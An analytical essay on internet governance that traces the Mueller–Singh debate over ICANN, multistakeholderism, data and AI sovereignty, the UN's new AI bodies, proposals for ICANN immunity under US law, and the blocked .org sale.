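ICANN's early history does not fit the word "popular" well. Mueller told Justin Hendrix in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (2025) that the US Commerce Department wanted ICANN to have members who would help elect its board. ICANN delayed the elections for three years and reduced the number of elected seats. Voters chose critics of the organisation, whom the rest of the board isolated, and ICANN then abolished the elections. The reforms that came with ICANN's independence made the board more accountable to the organised groups that take part in ICANN, but did not restore a general vote for users.

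Hill had doubted from the start that such institutions could represent the world. In 2017 about half of humanity was offline, and many of the rest could not follow discussions that were mainly in English and required technical knowledge and a lot of time. Mueller now concedes part of this. He told Hendrix that participation takes money and time, so specialists and businesses with a stake in the outcome do most of it.

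Hill also asked how users could take authority away from states, given that most past changes of sovereignty involved violence. In his 2018 comment, he agreed with Mueller that the internet needs transnational sovereignty. But he wrote that essentially all limits on national power in the past few centuries had come through treaties, and that governments were unlikely to give up control in any other way. He thought it was a fantasy that people could win control from states and corporations through "some undefined soft-power mechanisms".

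ICANN is a partial counterexample, because the United States gave up its role without a treaty. But only one government had to give up control. If dozens of governments require companies to store data domestically, each has a reason to wait for the others to stop first, and treaties exist largely to solve that kind of problem. On this point Hill's argument seems stronger than Mueller's, at least until someone describes the alternative to a treaty in more detail.

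### What companies would do with the space

Singh's main worry about weakening the authority of states is that corporations will take their place. In his messages to Kleinwächter in January 2022, he asked whether corporations should have the same right as the government to decide Germany's digital policy. He also asked who had chosen the usual list of stakeholders in internet governance, which includes business and engineers as separate groups but not trade unions or farmers.

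Mueller expected online platforms to moderate content according to their users' preferences. In his review, Hill asked what would stop them from moderating it for profit if there were no consumer protection law. Mueller relied on competition to correct them, while Hill saw markets becoming more concentrated.

Part of Mueller's answer is that states are no better. He said in 2024 that they are among the main sources of censorship, cybercrime and espionage, and he told Hendrix that they have the same problems of monopoly and unequal power as private bodies. He also thinks market choice matters, and points to how users and advertisers reacted when Elon Musk bought Twitter. But the network effects that he expects to hold the internet together also keep people on a dominant platform, because their friends and customers are there, so someone who dislikes its rules may have no useful alternative.

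In the same keynote he accepted that states should still prosecute violent criminals, disable ransomware gangs, and deter fraud and the abuse of private data. He also said that ICANN and similar bodies are not designed to handle content moderation, digital currencies or liability for AI. His case for rule by non-state actors is therefore strongest for names, addresses and technical standards. Most of what Singh wanted a UN committee to discuss, such as tax, competition and privacy, falls outside those areas.

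### Klimburg's objection

Mueller has also annoyed people who share his dislike of government control. In the 2024 keynote he asked the internet community to give up the word "multistakeholder". He wanted the community to admit that it stood for government by non-state actors. He said that any organisation can invite a lot of people and use the label, and that the real question is who decides. Singh had been asking much the same question about the OECD for years.

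Alexander Klimburg, a cybersecurity scholar at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, answered in *The Internet’s Two Bodies*, published by CircleID in November 2024. He argued that internet governance gets its legitimacy from the wide variety of participants, and that deliberation can confer legitimacy just as voting can. He defended the Tunis Agenda's division of roles as a bargain that still worked. He also thought Mueller had exaggerated the threat from Western governments. The US government, for example, had exempted the domain name system from new rules on critical infrastructure.

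Mueller replied for the Internet Governance Project that participation is meaningless unless participants can make decisions or hold the decision-makers to account. He had spent twenty years giving "input" to ICANN and UN bodies that could ignore it. He accused Klimburg of drawing the internet's institutions into an American-led digital cold war, in which the pursuit of national security would replace a compatible global network with "jurisdictional fragmentation".

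In December Klimburg responded on CircleID with *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents*. He warned that it was dangerous to stay away from intergovernmental talks because governments could undo decades of work by non-state actors. He wanted ICANN to act more like the International Committee of the Red Cross, which attends every negotiation that could affect humanitarian law, even those it thinks should not be happening. He also argued that giving up the word "multistakeholder" would leave China and others free to redefine it as a process in which states decide alone.

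Klimburg's argument about tactics is stronger than Mueller's. Governments were going to negotiate the cybercrime convention whether or not Mueller approved, and the groups that took part could at least argue for safeguards. But Klimburg doesn't really answer Mueller's question about who decides.

Because governments have limited but real powers inside ICANN, he asks whether non-state groups should have similar powers in UN bodies where governments make policy. ICANN's board needs a 60 per cent vote to reject consensus advice from its governmental committee. Requiring a similar vote before a UN committee could overrule its advisory groups would partly address Prakash's complaint that CIRP could ignore its advisers. Neither CIRP nor India's 2013 proposal included such a rule.

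### Data and artificial intelligence

Singh and Mueller do not appear to have debated data or AI with each other directly. Their separate positions are far apart, though.

Singh has argued for national and community control of data. He served on an expert committee, appointed by the Indian government in 2019, that recommended giving communities rights over non-personal data about them and making companies share some of it. *Taking national data seriously*, an opinion piece that appears to be his and was reposted by Chinmaya IAS, argues that much of the data in a digital economy belongs to communities, and that India may need to regulate data closely in important sectors so that the data serves social purposes and is available to domestic businesses. It concludes that India should preserve its "data policy space", meaning its freedom to make such rules.

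This is alignment in Mueller's sense. It is compatible with Singh's call for global rules, since a global agreement could protect each country's freedom to regulate data. But such an agreement would permit the national borders that Mueller wants to keep off the internet. Singh's case also depends on the state using its power over data for the public's benefit. The Internet Democracy Project examined India's claims to data sovereignty and found no single official version of them. It asked whether the claims were consistent with citizens' rights, as Kovacs, who founded the project, and others had earlier asked about CIRP.

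Mueller thinks sovereignty over AI is largely unworkable. He told Hendrix that a government may not want the Chinese model DeepSeek, but anyone can copy it because it is open source. He predicted that Europe would not get a "EuroStack", a proposed set of European digital infrastructure, because the technology is global. Hendrix pointed out that many governments were moving towards more sovereign control. Mueller agreed, but expected them to learn from experience that such control doesn't work.

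Mueller is just as sceptical of global rules for AI. In 2024 he said he laughed when the UN, the OECD or groups of computer scientists called for them. He argues that ICANN had a root zone that everyone needed, whereas AI has no central point of control and no similar reason for rival states to cooperate. This overlooks hardware, because very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and the United States has restricted exports of them since 2022. However, control over chips gives one government leverage over the others, much as the root zone did in 2005, and is unlikely to persuade them to accept a common institution.

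Mueller admits that he has no replacement. He told Hendrix that the nation-state would not produce a better balance between markets and regulation, that an agreement among states looked unlikely to produce one, and that private institutions seemed unable to do so because they can't impose hard rules. He could answer Singh on domain names by pointing to ICANN, but he has no working alternative for AI.

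### The UN's summit review and AI bodies

The UN finished its twenty-year review of the World Summit in December 2025. The review made the IGF permanent, but IT for Change was disappointed with the rest. In Bot Populi's *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, the group noted that the final text calls for efforts to tackle concentrated market power but sets up no dedicated intergovernmental talks on it, and creates no public fund for digital infrastructure in poorer countries. IT for Change wants both, along with levies on technology companies and an international "AI constitution". The group also conceded that a UN close to an existential crisis may not be the best place to write lasting rules.

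Mueller had been blunter that May, telling Hendrix that the UN had never been relevant to the main debates on digital policy. He said it would become relevant only if powerful states decided to use it for a treaty or a regulatory institution, and he saw no sign of that.

The UN has since set up two bodies on AI. In *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, describes how the General Assembly agreed their terms in August 2025. The first is a scientific panel of forty experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and the panel elected the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs.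 The second is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other stakeholders discuss cooperation and share what they have learned.

Governments agreed more in the vote than Mueller's 2018 article would suggest, but they agreed on a panel that reviews research. The dialogue's mandate is closer to the IGF's than to that of the OECD digital committee, which drafts principles for governments to adopt. Developing countries therefore have a UN forum on AI, but not yet the policy-making body that Singh has wanted since 2010.

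## The argument between Mueller and Singh over US law and ICANN

The US Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN expire on 1 October 2016, giving up its power to block changes to the root zone. This ended the American oversight that India had wanted CIRP to take over, and Mueller thought it removed most of the grounds for enhanced cooperation.

But ICANN was still a California non-profit corporation. American courts could hear cases against it, Congress could pass laws governing it, and it had to obey US trade sanctions. California law became more important, because stakeholder groups had replaced the Commerce Department as a check on ICANN's board, and their power to remove directors came from that law.

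In *Jurisdiction*, written that July, Prakash (2016) argued that the transition would not reduce American power over the domain name system. Larry Strickling, the official in charge of the transition, had told Congress that a plan to move ICANN abroad would not meet his criteria. The new bylaws also required the subsidiary that processes root zone changes to be a California corporation. Both facts support Prakash's complaint that Washington had settled the question of jurisdiction in advance, but he went too far in concluding that nothing had changed. He himself quoted Mueller's account of the Bush administration's threat to keep .xxx, a domain for pornography, out of the root. After the transition, the Commerce Department could no longer make that threat.

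Singh's side gave the transition more credit. In November 2016, eight Indian organisations congratulated the US government on an "important step in the right direction", then asked for ICANN to leave US jurisdiction. Singh was one of two contacts for their statement, *Internet's core resources are a global public good*.

### What American courts had done

The signatories wrote that American law could interfere with ICANN's global decisions, since .xxx and .africa were "already under litigation" in the United States. This was out of date for .xxx, whose case had been settled in 2013. Manwin, a pornography company, had sued ICANN and the domain's operator in California in 2011, alleging that they had broken competition law. The judge let part of the case proceed before the parties settled, and .xxx stayed in the root. The case shows that American competition law can be applied to ICANN, but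 the court did not overturn any of ICANN's policies.

The .africa case was better evidence. After a rival applicant sued, a US federal judge temporarily barred ICANN in April 2016 from giving the domain to the applicant that the African Union supported. ICANN could not add .africa to the root until February 2017. It eventually won the case, but an American court had delayed a domain intended for another continent by ten months.

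The statement also mentioned an attempt to seize Iran's country domain, .ir. In *Susan Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, people with court judgments against Iran, North Korea and Syria over terrorist attacks tried to collect by seizing domains and addresses that ICANN managed. They lost on appeal in August 2016. According to Law.co's summary, the court assumed that country domains could be seized as property, but refused to allow it in order to protect ICANN and others not liable for the attacks. Singh's side warned that another court might decide differently. That was possible, but the same concern for third parties would count against almost any attempt to seize a country's domain.

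### The proposal of August 2017

ICANN had promised to consider jurisdiction after the transition and set up a subgroup of its accountability working group for this. Mueller and Singh were both among the 75 active participants listed on ICANN's *Jurisdiction* page. The subgroup first met in August 2016, with the lawyer Greg Shatan as rapporteur. Its members disagreed about its purpose. Its written mandate was to focus on how ICANN settles disputes, but Singh and the Brazilian government thought the main issue was one country's legal power over a global body.

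The November statement had listed four remedies. ICANN could incorporate under international law or spread its functions among several countries. It could adopt a bylaw that would move it abroad automatically if the United States interfered. Or it could seek immunity under the US International Organizations Immunities Act, which IT for Change had proposed in October 2016 as an interim measure.

By 16 August 2017 Singh had settled on immunity for ICANN, which he proposed in *ISSUE* (2017), a thread on the subgroup's mailing list. He argued that US agencies and courts exist to uphold the American public interest, whereas ICANN makes policy for everyone, including people who have no vote in the United States. He wanted the immunity "tailored/customised" so that California non-profit law would still apply to ICANN, as would any other American law it strictly needed to function. This was a compromise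 for him, since it left ICANN in California and relied on an American statute.

### How immunity would have worked

The 1945 Act gives an organisation immunity from lawsuits and "every form of judicial process", and protects its property from search and confiscation. To qualify, an organisation must normally have the United States as a participant under a treaty or an act of Congress, and must be designated by the president by executive order. The president can limit the immunity when granting it and can withdraw it later.

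ICANN has no treaty or statute of this kind, so it would almost certainly have needed Congress to act. Congress had set a precedent in 1988, when it made the International Committee of the Red Cross eligible even though it is a private association. Singh accepted that both Congress and the president would have to act. In an earlier round of the argument, in February 2017, he called amending the law "simple work" (quoted in Ojedeji, 2017, *Blog post on ICANN's jurisdiction*).

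Singh found his main precedent in a study that Hans Corell, a former chief lawyer of the United Nations, wrote for ICANN in 2006 at its chief executive's request. Corell provisionally concluded that states do not grant immunities to bodies outside public international law, though there are exceptions, including some non-governmental organisations. He added that a state's flexibility might depend on its own interests. Most of his material came from Switzerland, including its agreement with the International Olympic Committee, but he also covered "a few very special entities" that had received immunities from the United States.

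One of these was the International Fertilizer Development Center, a non-profit incorporated in Alabama that received immunity by presidential order. A message in the thread *Multiple Layers of Jurisdiction Document* cites it as a precedent for ICANN. The centre shows that a corporation under state law can also have federal immunity, the combination Singh wanted. But the American government had wanted the centre, which grew out of an initiative by Henry Kissinger. ICANN would have been asking Congress for immunity, and many members of Congress had opposed its independence.

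Singh was reviving an option that ICANN's leadership had considered ten years earlier. In 2007 a report for ICANN's board recommended that the organization "explore the private international organization model", according to GigaLaw's *ICANN May Explore Becoming International Organization* (2007).

It was also unclear how much protection the Act would give. *Updated IGO Immunity Memo* (2016), a legal memorandum, explained that some American courts read it as granting absolute immunity and others did not. The Supreme Court settled this in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), ruling that international organisations have the same immunity as foreign governments, which can generally be sued in the United States over commercial activity. ICANN collects fees under contracts with the companies that run domains, so a court might well have allowed the .xxx competition case even if ICANN had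 had immunity under the Act.

### The exchange of 20 to 23 August

Mueller joined the thread on 20 August by replying to Thiago Jardim, a Brazilian diplomat who also wanted immunity for ICANN. Mueller wrote that nobody wanted ICANN to be immune from its own bylaws, which rest on California law. He argued that it needed "insulation from the vagaries of U.S. foreign policy" rather than "blanket immunity", along with insulation from other laws that would bypass its accountability to its global community.

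Singh answered the next day that this was what he was asking for. He said nobody was proposing blanket immunity, and he believed ICANN could be immune under the Act while remaining subject to California non-profit law. Since they now agreed on the objective, he asked whether such an arrangement would satisfy Mueller.

Later that day Mueller replied that Singh was asking Congress to pass a law specifically about ICANN. He called this "a wonderful gift to Ted Cruz", the Republican senator who had led the opposition to the transition. He argued that Cruz could fight that battle again, "only this time he would actually have some leverage", and that nobody knew what else Congress would put in the same bill. Mueller considered the plan impossible under the Trump administration and told Singh to give it up. He had made the same objection in February, when he asked whether the word "backfire" meant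 anything to non-Americans.

On 23 August, Singh called this a "travesty of logic". He argued that the unpredictability of American politics was the reason for seeking immunity, so it could not also be a reason against it. If Cruz and Trump could interfere with a request for immunity, he said, they could already do what they liked with an unprotected ICANN, and there would "always be a Ted Cruz". Singh thought the subgroup should recommend the right arrangement and let the US government decide when to act. He offered to include Mueller's more practical measures in the same report, for immediate use while ICANN pursued immunity.

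Singh was right that Congress could legislate against ICANN at any time, but Mueller had the stronger argument about tactics. In 2016 Cruz needed Congress to act to stop the transition, and it didn't. With a request for immunity, ICANN's supporters would have been the ones who needed a new law, and Cruz could have demanded something in return.

A more serious problem for Singh is that the Act lets a president withdraw immunity by executive order, so it would not have protected ICANN from a hostile president for long. At a meeting that October, Singh conceded that immunity under American law was not a perfect solution and called it "a climb down". His earlier idea, a bylaw that would move ICANN abroad if the United States interfered, would at least not have required asking Congress, although an American court could have tried to block the move.

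Singh also overstated how far Mueller agreed with him. On 23 August he interpreted Mueller as saying that immunity was desirable but impractical, although Mueller had endorsed only insulation. In the same message he complained that Mueller had never been sympathetic to the idea, even before Cruz and Trump became an issue.

### Immunity from which laws?

Other members had a more basic objection. Raphaël Beauregard-Lacroix, a recent law graduate, asked on 17 August how ICANN could be immune and still be subject to California's corporations code, which lets certain people sue it. Singh replied that this was why the immunity had to be tailored. Paul Rosenzweig, an American lawyer, then asked him to list the US laws from which ICANN should be immune, and whether it should be immune from other countries' laws too. Singh answered only the second question, saying that he wanted all countries to grant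 immunity together in an international agreement, once the United States had agreed.

Beauregard-Lacroix was not satisfied. He said that "public law", Singh's usual term, was too ambiguous to rely on, and that he could not support a recommendation without knowing "immunity from what". Jardim partly answered him by proposing to exempt ICANN when it makes and carries out global policy, and to have an independent tribunal hear the disputes that national courts no longer could.

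Singh did not list specific immunities because immunity usually consists of general protection with specified exceptions, as it does in the Act. But he had named only one definite exception, California non-profit law, and left the rest to an assessment that nobody had carried out. People who had dealt with ICANN for years could not tell which of their legal rights they would lose.

Shatan later said he believed that even partial immunity would have barred all the lawsuits involving ICANN that the subgroup had reviewed, because they concerned its core functions. This is a serious objection to any plan that removes access to courts before a tribunal exists to replace them. He also argued that immunity from suit would not have helped in the .ir case, since ICANN was not a party. This second argument is doubtful because the Act covers every form of judicial process, which should include an order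 served on ICANN to hand over a domain.

Rosenzweig also denied that American law was special. He argued that ICANN must obey French law in France and Indian law in India, and that only the law on corporate governance depends on where it is incorporated. Jardim replied, more convincingly, that a foreign government that wanted to change the root would usually need American authorities to enforce its order, whereas the United States could enforce its own.

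### Recommendations and dissents

In June 2017 the working group's leadership ruled out moving ICANN or making it immune from US law. After protests from Mueller and others, it clarified that members could still propose partial immunity, but they never reached a decision on it.

The final recommendations, in ICANN's *CCWG-Accountability WS2 Jurisdiction Sub-group Recommendations* (2017), dealt with two narrower problems, the first of which was sanctions. ICANN needs a licence from the US Treasury to do business with a company in a sanctioned country, but had no obligation to apply for one. The subgroup recommended that ICANN apply for a licence and use its "best efforts" to obtain it whenever a qualified company wanted to sell domain names or run a new top-level domain. It also recommended that ICANN seek a general licence covering whole classes of transactions, and tell sellers outside the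 United States that a contract with ICANN does not in itself oblige them to apply American sanctions.

The second problem was that ICANN's standard contracts did not specify which country's law applied, and required the companies that run top-level domains to take disputes to arbitration in Los Angeles. The subgroup favoured offering a menu of laws and arbitration locations.

The sanctions proposals come close to the insulation from foreign policy that Mueller wanted, and they need no act of Congress. But the Treasury can refuse a licence, and the proposals do not address courts or future legislation. Brazil dissented for this reason. Jardim proposed immunity with exceptions for matters such as employment disputes and contracts with local suppliers at a meeting in Abu Dhabi on 27 October 2017 (transcript in ICANN 2018).

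In *Dissenting opinion with regard to CCWG-Accountability WS2 Jurisdiction Subgroup Draft Recommendations*, Singh (2017) supported Brazil and added his own complaints. He wanted the report to state plainly that the US government must grant a general licence. He also noticed that the options on contracts included keeping things as they were and applying California law to everyone. Most of all he objected to the process, in which "every time seemed to be the wrong time". When members proposed immunity, Shatan told them it was too early to discuss solutions, and then the leadership tried to rule immunity out.

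Shatan replied in Abu Dhabi that members had discussed immunity repeatedly and at great length, often when it was not on the agenda. Singh asked why it had never been on the agenda. David McAuley, who opposed immunity and thought he had attended every meeting, called the process extremely fair. Both accounts can be true if the group discussed immunity at length but never formally considered it.

Singh did win one change. The October draft had not mentioned immunity, but the November report recorded that the discussion was unfinished, as Jorge Cancio of Switzerland had suggested. It called the concerns legitimate and suggested that a further process "of some kind should be considered". According to Digital Watch's *Jurisdiction issues in focus at ICANN60* (2017), someone at that week's meetings proposed a new working group solely on immunity.

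ICANN's board accepted the recommendations in November 2019. The one on new top-level domains could help applicants only when ICANN next invited applications, which it scheduled for April 2026. Sanctions remained a concern, and *Restraining ICANN* (Pérez Fernández, 2023) analysed their impact on the organisation. There was less progress on immunity. The subgroup had suggested that ICANN's next accountability review could continue the discussion, but none of the review's five recommendations in 2020 concerned immunity.

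### The .org sale

Jurisdiction came up again that year over .org, the domain that many non-profits use. The Internet Society had agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, and ICANN had to approve the transfer. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, asked ICANN for information in January 2020. On 15 April he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval", according to ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings*.

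ICANN postponed its decision, then refused consent two weeks later. Search Engine Journal's *ICANN Blocks Sale of .Org Domain Registry* reported that it cited the public interest and "unacceptable uncertainty" about the registry's future. The letter may not have decided the matter, since many non-profits had also campaigned against the sale. But no official outside the United States had comparable authority over ICANN, which supports Singh's argument about unequal power. In the mailing-list thread *Sale of .ORG REJECTED* (2020), Kleinwächter wrote that the jurisdiction issue would "come back soon".

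However, Singh's proposal would probably not have prevented the intervention, because the attorney general was supervising ICANN as a California non-profit, under the body of law that Singh wanted to keep. Privacy advocates such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had argued against the sale, welcomed the result (*ICANN Blocks .ORG Sale to Private Equity Firm*, EPIC, 2020). The law that lets ICANN's community hold its board to account also gives an official elected only by Californians a say over a domain that people use worldwide.
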